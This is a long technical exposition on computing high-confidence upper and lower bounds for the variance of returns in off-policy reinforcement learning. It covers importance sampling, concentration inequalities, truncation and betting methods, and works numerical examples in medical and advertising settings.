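# High-confidence bounds on the variance of returns from importance-sampled data

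## The return, its variance and data from another policy

Reinforcement learning studies how a system should choose a sequence of actions when each action earns a numerical reward and also changes the situation for the next choice. A policy assigns a probability to every available action in each situation. Hospitals, retailers and engineers often have records of how one policy performed and want to know how a different one would perform before using it to dose patients or steer cars, for example. Estimating this from the existing records is called off-policy evaluation.

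Most work on off-policy evaluation concerns the new policy's average result. But results also vary from one run to the next, and someone may want an upper limit on that variation, with a stated chance of error, before running the new policy. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021) addressed this problem, which they described as open until then, in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*.

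Policies with the same mean return can differ in variance. Suppose two controllers for an insulin pump receive a daily score between 0 and 1. One scores 0.74 every day, and the other scores 1 on 74 days out of 100 and 0 on the rest. Their means are identical, but no patient would be indifferent between them. For this reason, Chandak and colleagues tested their method on a simulator of type 1 diabetes. They also tested it on a simulated recommender system, where erratic customer experience can cost money. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) adds the examples of robotics and autonomous driving, where designers want machines that interact with people to behave predictably.

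Trials of new dosing policies in medicine are scarce, for ethical and practical reasons, and according to *Insulin4RL* (2026), a data set on insulin management in intensive care, off-policy evaluation has become the de facto standard for assessing safety as well as efficacy. Safety is often assessed by the mean return. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* trained 200 models and selected the one with the highest lower 95% confidence limit on its estimated mean return. This is a cautious way to choose by mean return, but it does not measure how much patients' outcomes would vary around the mean.

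### Episodes, returns and confidence bounds

An episode is one complete run of a decision process, such as a day of insulin dosing or a customer's visit to a website. At step j the policy observes a state S_j, takes an action A_j and receives a reward R_j. The return G is the total reward of the episode:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + ⋯

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less, unless γ = 1, in which case the return G is the plain sum of the rewards. Throughout, G lies in a known range from G_min to G_max. This range can be calculated if each reward has known limits and episodes have a known maximum length.

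The behaviour policy β produced the recorded data, and the evaluation policy π is the new policy. E_β denotes an average over episodes that β generates, and E_π an average over episodes that π would generate. The return G of the new policy has mean μ = E_π[G] and variance σ² = E_π[(G − μ)²].

σ² cannot be determined exactly from a finite amount of data, so the aim is a confidence bound. A one-sided upper bound U is a number computed from the data such that Pr(σ² ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ, where the failure probability δ is the largest permitted chance that the bound is wrong. A one-sided lower bound L satisfies Pr(L ≤ σ²) ≥ 1 − δ. For a two-sided interval [L, U], both bounds must hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. An upper bound is enough if the only concern is that returns vary too much.

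The probability is over the random data, since σ² is fixed but unknown. With δ = 0.05, if an analyst repeatedly collected new episodes and computed U from each new set, U would fall below σ² in at most 5% of repetitions in the long run. A bound has guaranteed coverage if this holds at every sample size, not just approximately when the sample is large.

### Reweighting the record

Episodes occur in β's data at different rates than they would under π. Importance sampling, a classical statistical technique, corrects for this by weighting each episode by its probability under π divided by its probability under β. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) applied the technique to policy evaluation in reinforcement learning.

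The probability of a particular episode h under π is a product of factors from the environment and factors from the policy:

Pr_π(h) = d(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(r₀, s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(r₁, s₂|s₁, a₁) ⋯

Here d gives the probability of the starting state and P the probability of each reward and next state. The probability under β has the same form, with β in place of π. Divide one by the other, and every environment factor cancels. What remains is the importance ratio:

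ρ(h) = Pr_π(h) / Pr_β(h) = [π(a₀|s₀)/β(a₀|s₀)] · [π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁)] ⋯

So an analyst can compute ρ without any model of the patient, the customer or the road. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues show that the cancellation survives even when rewards and transitions depend on the whole history of the episode. Now let f be any quantity that the episode determines. Multiplying and dividing by Pr_β(h) gives

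E_π[f] = Σ_h Pr_π(h) f(h) = Σ_h Pr_β(h) ρ(h) f(h) = E_β[ρf].

This is the reweighting identity. Setting f = 1 gives E_β[ρ] = 1. Setting f = G gives E_β[ρG] = μ, so the importance-weighted return ρG has the same mean under β as the return G has under the new policy.

In a small example, each episode is one choice between two actions, and the analyst knows in advance only that returns lie between 0 and 1.

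| Action | G | Probability under β | Probability under π | ρ | ρG | ρG² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.44 | 1.152 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.008 |

Under π, the mean return is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The second moment, or mean squared return, is 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.58. The variance is the second moment minus the squared mean, 0.58 − 0.74² = 0.0324. Under β, which picks each action half the time, ρG averages (1.44 + 0.04)/2 = 0.74 and ρG² averages (1.152 + 0.008)/2 = 0.58. By the identity, these equal the mean and second moment under π.

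These are averages over all the data that β might produce. An estimate from a single dataset can differ from them, which is why bounds are needed. For example, if β happens to take the first action in six episodes out of ten, the weighted returns average 0.88, which is higher than the return from either action.

### What the identity requires

Dividing by Pr_β(h) makes sense only if β can produce every episode that π can. Precup and colleagues required β to give every action some probability in every state, but β only needs to do so for the actions π might take. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows that when this condition fails and returns are never negative, the expected weighted average is at most μ, because it leaves out the episodes β cannot produce. A lower bound on μ therefore stays valid, but an upper bound may not.

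The error can make the variance estimate too large or too small. If β in the example always took the first action, the weighted averages would be 0.72 for the return and 0.576 for its square. The apparent variance would be 0.576 − 0.5184 = 0.0576, which is too large. If β always took the second action, the same calculation would give 0.004 − 0.0004 = 0.0036, a ninth of the true variance.

The analyst must also know the probability that β gave to each recorded action, but doesn't need the rest of the policy. Automated systems can log these probabilities, but a doctor's decisions come without them. They can be estimated from the record, but any errors carry over into the ratios. An analyst who put β's probability for the first action at 0.6 instead of 0.5 would compute ratios of 1.5 and 0.25. With unlimited data, the analyst would then get a mean of 0.625 and a variance of about 0.094, which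 is nearly three times the true variance. In *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, Chandak and colleagues conclude that their bounds lose guaranteed coverage when estimated probabilities replace the real ones, even if the estimates converge to the right values as data accumulate. If the doctor acted on something that the record omits, the estimates need not converge to the right values.

Independence between episodes matters for the confidence bounds because they rely on errors averaging out across episodes, and dependent episodes may share their errors. Successive days of one patient's treatment, for example, may not be independent. The identity does not require independence because it concerns one episode at a time. The episodes can come from different behaviour policies, as long as each is recorded with the action probabilities of the policy that produced it.

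For the environment factors to cancel, the environment must also be the same for both policies, so future patients or customers must behave like those in the record. Reweighting corrects only for a change of policy. *Insulin4RL* warns that a harmful policy can look beneficial in retrospect when the data set no longer reflects the intended setting.

### Three variances that are easy to confuse

The return variance σ² measures how much G would vary from episode to episode if π were run. In the example it is 0.0324, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.18. Collecting more data does not reduce it, because it is a property of the policy in its environment.

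The weighted returns have their own variance under β. In the example, ρG is 1.44 or 0.04 with equal probability, so each value lies 0.7 from the mean and the variance is 0.49, which is fifteen times σ².

An estimate of the mean also has a variance. The average of n independent weighted returns has variance 0.49/n, or 0.00049 with a thousand episodes, which shrinks to zero as data accumulate. This variance measures how precisely the analyst knows μ, and it can be small even when the policy's returns vary widely. Running π itself would give 0.0324/n, so estimating the mean equally precisely from β's data takes about fifteen times as many episodes. Much of the literature on "variance reduction" is about this kind of precision. For example, *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* (2026) treats choosing a behaviour policy as a problem of minimising the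 estimator's variance, and *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (2025) also seeks return estimates with lower variance.

The ordinary sample variance of the weighted returns is easily mistaken for an estimate of σ², because their average estimates μ. In this case it converges to 0.49, but σ² cannot exceed 0.25 because the returns lie between 0 and 1.

The error arises because squaring the weighted return also squares the ratio ρ. One factor of ρ converts an average under β into an average under π, and the other remains in the average. In the present notation, an identity from the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* (Owen, 2018) is E_β[ρ²G²] = E_π[ρG²]. The sample variance of weighted returns therefore converges to E_π[ρG²] − μ², which in the example is 1.0376 − 0.5476 = 0.49.

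Chandak and colleagues give a starker example in their paper on variance estimation. One action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The evaluation policy always takes the rewarded action, so its return is always 1 and its variance is zero. The behaviour policy takes each action half the time, so the importance ratio is 2 for the rewarded action and 0 for the other. With two recorded episodes, the sample variance of the weighted returns is equally likely to be 0, when both contain the same action, or 2, when they differ. Its average is therefore 1 rather than zero, and it still converges to 1 with unlimited data.

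The mistake can also understate the variance. Owen points out that when the quantity of interest is positive, sampling in proportion to its value times its target probability makes every weighted value identical. In the two-action example, the β that does this takes the first action with probability 0.72/0.74, or about 0.973. Both weighted returns then equal 0.74, so their sample variance is zero, while σ² is still 0.0324. This β is also ideal for estimating the mean, so the better the data collection is designed for that purpose, the more the naive calculation understates the variance.

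### The variance as two means

The way out is to square the return first and weight it afterwards. Any variance equals the second moment minus the squared mean, and the reweighting identity applies to each part, with f = G² for one and f = G for the other:

σ² = E_π[G²] − (E_π[G])² = E_β[ρG²] − (E_β[ρG])².

This is the two-moment identity. The ratio ρ enters each average only to the first power, so no extra factor of ρ remains. In the example, the identity gives 0.58 − 0.74² = 0.0324 from quantities in β's records. Some learning methods that penalise risk use the same subtraction. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) lists tracking the second moment and subtracting the squared mean as one of two ways to obtain the variance of the return.

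Replacing the two expectations with sample averages gives an estimate that converges to σ², though squaring an estimated mean introduces some bias at any finite sample size. Both expectations are means of quantities an analyst can compute for each episode, ρG² and ρG, which helps in constructing a bound. Chandak and colleagues built their variance bound on already existing methods for bounding a mean from weighted data.

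## Confidence bounds for a mean under importance weights

Let X₁, …, X_n be independent observations with the same mean, each between 0 and a known limit b, and let X̄ be their average. For a variance bound, X will be ρG or ρG², with one observation per episode. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

E[X] ≤ X̄ + b · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Replacing the plus sign with a minus gives a lower bound. The amount added or subtracted, called the half-width, is proportional to the range b, because the inequality uses no other information about how the observations scatter and must allow for the worst case, in which every observation is either 0 or b. The half-width is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. Raising the confidence level increases it comparatively little, because δ enters only through a logarithm.

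In the two-action example, the largest ratio is 1.8 and returns are at most 1, so ρG lies between 0 and 1.8. Suppose the record holds 10,000 episodes and δ is 0.0125, a quarter of 0.05, because a two-sided variance interval can use up to four one-sided bounds. Then ln(1/δ) is about 4.38 and the half-width is 1.8 × 0.0148, or about 0.0266. If the weighted returns average 0.74, the upper bound on the mean return is 0.767 and the lower bound is 0.713. The weighted squares ρG² have the same limits, so Hoeffding's inequality gives them the same half-width around 0.58. A δ ten times smaller would widen these bounds by less than a quarter.

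Hoeffding's half-width is the same whether the observations are scattered or nearly identical. Older inequalities by Bernstein and Bennett take advantage of a low variance, but they require the analyst to know that variance. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a version that uses the sample variance V instead. After rescaling to the range from 0 to b, it says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

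E[X] ≤ X̄ + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

V is the variance of the weighted observations (0.49 for ρG in the example), not the return variance σ². The square-root term depends on this variance and not on the range. The last term still contains b, to account for rare large values that the sample may have missed, but it shrinks as 1/n rather than 1/√n. The logarithm contains 2/δ because the proof allocates part of the failure probability to the error in V.

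The table gives the half-widths for ρG at δ = 0.0125, assuming that the sample variance comes out at exactly 0.49.

| Episodes | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein: scatter term | Range term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.266 | 0.223 | 0.215 | 0.438 |
| 1,000 | 0.084 | 0.071 | 0.021 | 0.092 |
| 10,000 | 0.0266 | 0.0223 | 0.0021 | 0.0244 |
| 100,000 | 0.0084 | 0.0071 | 0.0002 | 0.0073 |

The empirical Bernstein bound becomes tighter than Hoeffding's at about 2,400 episodes. The improvement is modest because ρG takes two widely separated values, so its variance is not much below the maximum for its range.

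### Long episodes and enormous weights

A range of 1.8 is unusually small. The importance ratio is a product with one factor per step, and its largest possible value grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Chandak and colleagues describe a ten-step episode in which β's action probabilities can be as low as about 0.1. If π is nearly certain to take those actions, each factor is near 10 and the product is near 10¹⁰, even though returns lie between 0 and 1.

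With b = 10¹⁰ and 10,000 episodes, Hoeffding's half-width is about 148 million. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 2 × 10²² episodes. The empirical Bernstein bound is far tighter but still impractical, since its range term alone would require more than a trillion episodes.

No inequality can remove all of this difficulty. Suppose β chooses uniformly among ten actions at each of ten steps, while π always takes one particular action in each state. A recorded episode matches π at every step with probability 10⁻¹⁰, in which case its ratio is 10¹⁰; otherwise its ratio is zero. Among 10,000 episodes, the chance of even one match is about one in a million, so the weighted returns will almost certainly all be zero whether π always earns 0 or always earns 1. Any upper bound that uses only these weighted returns and has guaranteed coverage must therefore nearly always be at least 1, which is no tighter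 than the known maximum return.

When the policies are closer together, the theoretical range of the weighted returns can be far wider than the range seen in the data. Thomas and colleagues simulated a simplified version of the mountain-car problem, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. Episodes lasted 20 steps, and the evaluation policy was made by adjusting the behaviour policy in the direction of improvement. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest in 100,000 episodes was about 316, and the average was 0.191.

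### Truncating the upper tail

Thomas and colleagues dealt with the range by replacing every weighted return above a threshold c with c itself. Write Y = min(X, c), where X is never negative, and let V_Y be the sample variance of the truncated values. If all episodes share one threshold, their theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

E[X] ≥ Ȳ − √( 2V_Y ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

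This is the empirical Bernstein bound for Y, with c in place of b. The analyst no longer needs to know b, which helps because finding the largest possible ratio can require searching every state and action. The general theorem also allows a separate threshold for each episode, which is useful when several behaviour policies produced the data and some are much further from π than others.

The lower bound on E[Y] also holds for E[X] because truncation never raises a value, so E[Y] is at most E[X]. An upper bound on E[Y] may not hold for E[X], since it can still be below E[X]. In the two-action example, truncating at c = 1 turns the weighted returns 1.44 and 0.04 into 1 and 0.04, which lowers the mean from 0.74 to 0.52. With 10,000 episodes, a Hoeffding upper bound on the truncated mean would be about 0.535 and would fall below the true mean practically every time.

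In the same example, a threshold that is too low would keep any lower bound below about 0.52. A threshold that is too high brings back the range problem. In the mountain-car data, the best threshold was around 100.

The theorem requires thresholds that do not depend on the data in the bound. If an analyst tried many thresholds on the same episodes and kept the highest lower bound, the choice would favor bounds that were too high by chance, and the stated δ would no longer apply. Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside one twentieth of the episodes to choose the threshold c. For each candidate c, they used the mean and variance of the truncated values in this small set to predict the bound that the remaining episodes would give, and chose the c with the highest prediction. Their returns were scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so they also required c to be at least 1. They then computed the actual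 bound from the remaining episodes only, so a poor choice of c could loosen the bound but not invalidate it. They called the procedure ad hoc and based the one-twentieth share on preliminary experiments.

On the mountain-car data, the truncated lower bound on the mean return was 0.154 at 95% confidence. The ordinary empirical Bernstein bound was −129,703 and Hoeffding's was −5,831,000, both uninformative because the return cannot be negative. An older inequality by Anderson, which depends on the largest observed value rather than the largest possible one, gave 0.055. It requires identically distributed observations, so all the episodes must come from one behaviour policy.

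The second experiment used an advertising simulator that Adobe had trained on data from a large company's website. At each of 20 steps the policy chose between two classes of advertisement, and a click earned a reward of 1. The existing policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per episode and the new one about 0.086, a difference of only about a hundredth of a click. With 2 million episodes from the existing policy, the 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just enough to certify an improvement. With 5 million it was 0.0803. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22 clicks. The site had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so 2 million episodes was a realistic sample, but a hospital would have far fewer patients.

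### Upper bounds by switching the tail

An upper bound on the variance σ² also requires an upper bound on the mean E_π[G²], because the second moment enters the variance with a plus sign. Truncation fails to provide this upper bound.

Chandak and colleagues found a way to turn the distribution around. Let f be either G or G², and let ξ be a fixed number that f can never exceed. Subtract ξ from f before weighting. Since the ratio ρ averages 1 under β,

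E_β[ρ(f − ξ)] = E_β[ρf] − ξ · E_β[ρ] = E_π[f] − ξ.

The quantity ρ(f − ξ) is never positive, so its long tail now points downwards. Raising every value below −c to −c cannot lower the mean, so an upper bound on the truncated mean is also an upper bound on E_π[f] − ξ. Adding ξ gives an upper bound on E_π[f]. In practice, an analyst can apply the lower bound of Thomas and colleagues to ρ(ξ − f), which is never negative, and subtract the result from ξ.

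With ξ = 1 in the two-action example, ρ(1 − G) is 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 for the first action and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the second. Their average is 0.26, and 1 − 0.26 = 0.74, which is the correct mean.

The subtracted term is a control variate, meaning a quantity with a known mean that an analyst adds or subtracts to change an estimate's variance. Here it moves the tail and also reduces the variance from 0.49 for ρG to 0.01 for ρ(1 − G). With 10,000 episodes, the empirical Bernstein half-width falls from 0.0244 to 0.0053. Most of the variation in ρG comes from ρ, so subtracting ρ removes most of it. When returns are usually close to zero, as in the advertising problem, subtracting ρ increases the variance instead, because ρG hardly varies while ρ(1 − G) varies almost as much as ρ. Chandak and colleagues write their theorem as an equality between the confidence intervals with and without ξ, but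 only the means are equal, and the widths can be very different.

Switching the tail also gives some protection when β cannot produce every episode that π can. Missing episodes add nothing to the average of ρ(ξ − f), so their absence can only lower that average and raise the upper bound on E_π[f], as if f took its maximum value in every missing episode. For example, if β always took the first action, ρ would be 0.9 and ρ(1 − G) would be 0.18, so the bound would settle at 0.82, which is loose but still above 0.74.

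A lower bound may also need a shift, because truncation requires non-negative values and ρG can be negative if returns can be. The same algebra justifies subtracting the smallest possible return before weighting and adding it back afterwards.

### Weighting rewards step by step

So far each return has carried the ratio for the whole episode. But a reward at step j cannot depend on actions taken later, so the ratios of those later actions add noise and no information. Write ρ(0, j) for the product of the ratios from step 0 to step j. Given everything that has happened up to step j, the product of the remaining ratios averages 1, and an analyst can drop it without changing the mean:

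μ = E_β[ ρ(0,0)R₀ + ρ(0,1)γR₁ + ρ(0,2)γ²R₂ + ⋯ ].

This is per-decision importance sampling, which goes back to Precup and colleagues. It does not apply directly to G², because squaring a sum of rewards produces products of rewards from different steps. Chandak and colleagues extended it by giving each product the ratio up to the later of its two steps:

E_β[ρG²] = E_β[ Σᵢ Σⱼ ρ(0, max(i, j)) γ^(i+j) RᵢRⱼ ].

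They call this coupled-decision importance sampling. For two steps and γ = 1, the sum inside the brackets is

ρ(0,0)R₀² + ρ(0,1)(2R₀R₁ + R₁²).

How much this helps depends on when the rewards arrive. It makes no difference if the only reward comes at the last step. Even when rewards are spread evenly, the worst case barely improves. If each reward is at most 0.1 in the ten-step example with ratios up to 10, the largest possible weighted return falls from 10¹⁰ to about 1.1 × 10⁹, so truncation is still necessary. The benefit is that weighted returns typically vary less. Chandak and colleagues saw this reduction in a small grid world, but not in their diabetes and recommender problems, where the policy in effect makes a single decision per episode.

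Step-by-step weights also work with the tail switch. The upper bound on the mean return uses Rⱼ − R_max in place of each reward Rⱼ, where R_max is the largest possible reward, so every term is zero or negative. For the second moment, RᵢRⱼ − ξ_R replaces each product RᵢRⱼ, where ξ_R = max(R_min², R_max²) and R_min is the smallest possible reward. We then add back ΓR_max for the mean and Γ²ξ_R for the second moment, where Γ = 1 + γ + γ² + ⋯ is the sum of the discount factors over the episode.

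The amount added back must match the amount subtracted at every step. For a sum from step 0 to step T, Chandak and colleagues give Γ as (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which leaves out one step, so summing the discount factors directly in code is safer.

Episodes of different lengths must be padded to the same length, with zero rewards and an unchanged ratio after the episode ends. Without padding, the bound can be invalid. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 until a task is finished, the time limit is ten steps and π always finishes in one. The mean return is −1. An analyst who took R_max = −1 and skipped the padding would subtract −1 once and add back −10, giving an upper bound close to −10, which is below the true mean. With padding, some rewards are zero, so R_max must be 0 and the error disappears. The reward limits must include zero whenever episodes can end early.

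### A gap in the lower bound on the second moment

Coupled weights cause a problem in the published lower bound on the second moment. The truncation theorem requires nonnegative variables, and Chandak and colleagues omit the shift because ρG² is never negative. But their algorithm applies the theorem to the coupled sum, which can be negative.

Take two steps with rewards 1 and −1 and no discounting. The return is 0, so ρG² is 0. The coupled sum is

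ρ(0,0) · 1 + ρ(0,1) · (−2 + 1) = ρ(0,0) − ρ(0,1),

which is negative whenever π is more likely than β to take the second step's action.

This can make the bound fail far more often than intended. Suppose the first step always earns 1 and has ratio 1. At the second step, π is equally likely to take a risky action, which earns −1, or a safe one, which earns 0. The return is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, and its second moment is 0.5. Now let β take the risky action only once in 100,000 episodes. The safe action gives a coupled sum of 1. The risky action has a ratio of 50,000 and gives a coupled sum of −49,999. The coupled sum still averages 0.5 under β, but about 90% of datasets with 10,000 episodes contain no risky action. In those datasets every coupled sum is 1, the sample variance is zero, and the lower bound is about 0.999, so a bound intended to fail in 1.25% of datasets is about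 twice the true value in 90% of them.

In this example, the error happens not to affect the final variance interval, because the upper bound on the squared mean is so loose that subtracting it gives a negative number. The proof of coverage still requires each component to be valid.

The fix is to make the rewards non-negative first, by padding every episode to the full horizon and then subtracting R_min from the reward at every step, including the padded ones. Every product of rewards is then non-negative, and so is the coupled sum. The shift adds the same constant, −ΓR_min, to every return, so the variance is unchanged as long as the analyst computes both the second moment and the mean from the shifted returns. In the example, adding 1 to each reward turns the returns 0 and 1 into 2 and 3, with a second moment of 6.5. The safe action now gives a coupled sum of 6.5 and the risky one gives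 4, so a dataset without risky actions yields a correct lower bound just under 6.5.

The padding with zeros has to come before the shift. Otherwise, short episodes would receive a smaller total shift than long ones, and the variance of the shifted returns would no longer be σ². A simpler fix is to go back to ρG² with the full ratio, but this gives more variable estimates. The published upper bound on the second moment does not have this problem, because RᵢRⱼ − ξ_R is never positive.

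### Newer bounds for a mean

Any valid bound on a mean can take the place of the truncated one, and statisticians have found tighter ones since 2015. The main advance treats estimation as gambling. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, test every candidate value m for the mean by betting against it. The gambler starts with one unit of money, and each observation changes this wealth by the rule

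W_i = W_{i−1} · (1 + ℓ_i(X_i − m)).

The gambler must choose the stake ℓ_i before seeing X_i, and must keep it small enough that wealth cannot become negative. If m is the true mean, the game is fair and wealth averages 1 whatever the stakes. By Markov's inequality, it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The confidence set consists of every m for which the gambler's wealth stayed below 1/δ. It has guaranteed coverage at every sample size, and good stakes adapt to the variance of the data. In simulations, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas got much narrower intervals than those from Hoeffding's inequality or earlier empirical Bernstein bounds. The betting intervals require only that each observation have the same mean given the earlier ones, so they are valid for independent episodes from several behaviour policies.

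Betting is usually presented for data between 0 and 1, but it also suits importance-weighted data, because a betting lower bound on the mean requires only non-negative observations, without a known range or truncation. To find the lower bound, the gambler bets that the mean is higher than m, with positive stakes ℓ_i. The worst outcome is X_i = 0, so wealth stays non-negative as long as ℓ_i is at most 1/m, however large X_i can be. The tail switch converts this lower bound into an upper bound.

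Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also derived an empirical Bernstein bound with an explicit formula. In *Empirical Bernstein in smooth Banach spaces*, Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2024) write that they know of no other such bound for scalars whose leading term matches the one available when the variance is known. For ρG in the two-action example, that leading term is √(2 × 0.49 × ln(80)/10,000), or about 0.0207. The Maurer–Pontil half-width was 0.0244, so a better inequality could narrow the interval only a little with this much data.

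The remaining room for improvement is mostly in small samples. Voráček and Orabona (2025) observed that a gambler with a fixed number of observations should care only about reaching the target by the end. Their method, STaR-Bets, recalculates each stake from the number of observations left and the factor by which wealth still has to grow. It stops betting once it reaches the target, whereas a gambler with fixed stakes can go on to lose the money again. Applied to Hoeffding's inequality, the recalculation never widens the interval and sometimes narrows it. In tests with 8 to 256 draws from Beta and Bernoulli distributions, STaR-Bets gave shorter intervals than Hoeffding's inequality, the empirical Bernstein bound and the betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. Voráček and Orabona proved that the width is close to optimal in large samples, but only for a version without the recalculation,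 and how much the recalculation helps is an open question. They assume identically distributed data between 0 and 1, and the Beta draws in their tests are much better behaved than importance-weighted returns.

Other researchers have changed the estimate instead of the inequality. Self-normalised weighting divides the sum of weighted returns by the sum of the ratios instead of by n. The resulting estimate always lies within the range of the observed returns, but it has some bias at finite sample sizes. When β in the two-action example takes the first action in six episodes out of ten, the self-normalised estimate is 0.76, whereas the ordinary weighted average is 0.88. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derived a lower bound that accounts for this bias by multiplying the estimate by a factor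 of at most 1, which falls as the policies diverge. They report tighter bounds than those of the main competing methods. But their theorem gives no upper bound, covers only single decisions in which exactly one action earns 1 and all others earn 0, and needs β's probabilities for actions that β did not take. It is therefore not yet a replacement when bounding the variance of multi-step returns.

An analyst who can influence how the data are collected can keep the weights small. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, estimate how often a simulated control system fails, and concentrate their samples on starting conditions that look dangerous. They draw a fixed share 1 − α of the samples from the original distribution, which caps every weight at 1/(1 − α), and apply the Maurer–Pontil inequality with this cap as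 the range. In a braking problem for adaptive cruise control, the gap between their bound and the true failure rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with close to 1/√n for a standard binomial bound. The same idea would work for policies. If π controlled a randomly chosen half of all episodes, no weight could exceed 2, whatever the length of the episode. Mixing the two policies equally at each action would give a much weaker cap, which would reach 1,024 after ten steps. The approach requires running π, which is acceptable in a simulator but is what an analyst with hospital records is trying to avoid.

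Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, avoid importance weights, arguing that bounds based on them can be very loose when the policies differ greatly or episodes are long. They work with the value function, which gives the expected future reward from each state and action and must satisfy a consistency condition called the Bellman equation. Their bounds are the highest and lowest mean returns implied by the functions that satisfy this condition closely enough on the data. The analyst does not need to know β, and there are no weights for a long horizon to inflate. But the analyst has to restrict the search to a class of sufficiently smooth functions, and the bounds may be wrong if the true value function is not in that class. Sobel introduced similar equations for the second moment in 1982, but Feng and colleagues bound only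 the mean.

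## Squaring the mean's interval and subtracting it

Any of these methods can give an interval for the mean return μ and another for the second moment, E_π[G²]. Squaring the mean's interval and subtracting the result from the second moment's interval gives an interval for the variance σ². Chandak and colleagues call the squaring step interval propagation because it turns an interval for one quantity into an interval for a function of that quantity.

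### Squaring an interval

Suppose μ lies in [L, U]. Then μ² lies in an interval with these ends:

- upper end: max(L², U²)
- lower end: 0 if [L, U] contains 0, and otherwise min(L², U²).

When returns are never negative, squaring the interval for the mean μ usually amounts to squaring each end. When returns can be negative, squaring may reverse the order of the ends, as when [−0.5, −0.3] becomes [0.09, 0.25]. If the interval contains 0, the lower end of the squared interval is 0, so [−0.1, 0.3] becomes [0, 0.09] rather than [0.01, 0.09], because μ could be 0.

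If 0 lies inside the interval for the mean μ, squaring only the ends makes the lower bound on μ² too high. The upper variance bound subtracts this lower bound, so it can fall below the true variance. For example, suppose the return is −0.2 or 0.2 with equal probability, so that μ is 0 and the variance σ² is 0.04. Suppose also that the interval for the mean is [−0.1, 0.3] and the upper bound on the second moment is 0.045, both of which are correct. Squaring only the ends gives a lower bound of 0.01 on μ², and so an upper variance bound of 0.045 − 0.01 = 0.035, which is too low. The correct lower bound on μ² is 0, which gives an upper variance bound of 0.045.

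Multiplying the mean's interval by itself with the general rule for interval products gives an interval that contains μ² but is wider than necessary. The rule takes the smallest and largest products of the endpoints, so [−0.1, 0.3] times itself gives [−0.03, 0.09]. The extra width arises because the rule allows the two factors to be different numbers.

Squaring adds no risk of failure. If [L, U] contains μ, the squared interval is certain to contain μ².

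The analyst should first clip the mean's interval to the known range of returns. Otherwise the interval's square can be enormous. The mountain-car bound of −129,703 squares to about 17 billion, and subtracting that would make the lower bound on the variance useless. Chandak and colleagues avoid this by capping the squared mean at max(G_min², G_max²). Clipping before squaring has the same effect on the upper end of the squared interval, and it can also raise the lower end. If returns lie between 0.5 and 1, for example, μ² is at least 0.25 whatever the data.

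### Subtracting the squared mean

Let [L₂, U₂] be the interval for the second moment. The two-moment interval for σ² has these ends:

- upper variance bound: U₂ minus the lower end of the squared mean's interval
- lower variance bound: L₂ minus the upper end of the squared mean's interval.

The variance is the second moment minus the squared mean, so its upper bound uses the lower end of the squared mean's interval, and its lower bound uses the upper end. For a given second moment, the variance is largest when the mean is closest to zero.

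In the two-action example, Hoeffding's inequality gave a half-width of 0.0266 for both averages, with 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.0125 for each one-sided bound. The calculation below assumes that the sample averages equal their true values.

| Quantity | True value | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 0.74 | [0.713, 0.767] |
| Squared mean | 0.5476 | [0.509, 0.588] |
| Second moment | 0.58 | [0.553, 0.607] |
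| Variance | 0.0324 | [−0.034, 0.098] |

The lower variance bound is 0.553 − 0.588 ≈ −0.034, and the upper bound is 0.607 − 0.509 = 0.098. A variance cannot be negative, so the analyst would report [0, 0.098]. Taking square roots gives an interval of [0, 0.31] for the standard deviation, whose true value is 0.18.

Each of the two averages is accurate to within 5% of its value, but the upper variance bound is three times the true variance. To see where the width comes from, let m be the average weighted return, with half-width h₁, and let m₂ be the average weighted square, with half-width h₂. As long as the mean's interval does not contain zero, the ends of its square are

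(m ± h₁)² = m² + h₁² ± 2mh₁.

Subtracting this from m₂ ± h₂ gives

σ² ∈ (m₂ − m² − h₁²) ± (h₂ + 2|m|h₁).

The half-width of the variance interval is therefore the second moment's half-width plus about 2|μ| times the mean's. In the example it is 0.0266 + 2 × 0.74 × 0.0266 = 0.066, and more than half of that comes from the mean. The term h₁² also shifts the whole interval down by 0.0007.

The factor 2|μ| is the absolute value of the squaring function's slope at μ, so an error in the mean has little effect when the mean is close to zero and a larger one the farther the mean is from zero. If the mean's interval contains zero, the squared interval runs from 0 to (|m| + h₁)², which is at most 4h₁².

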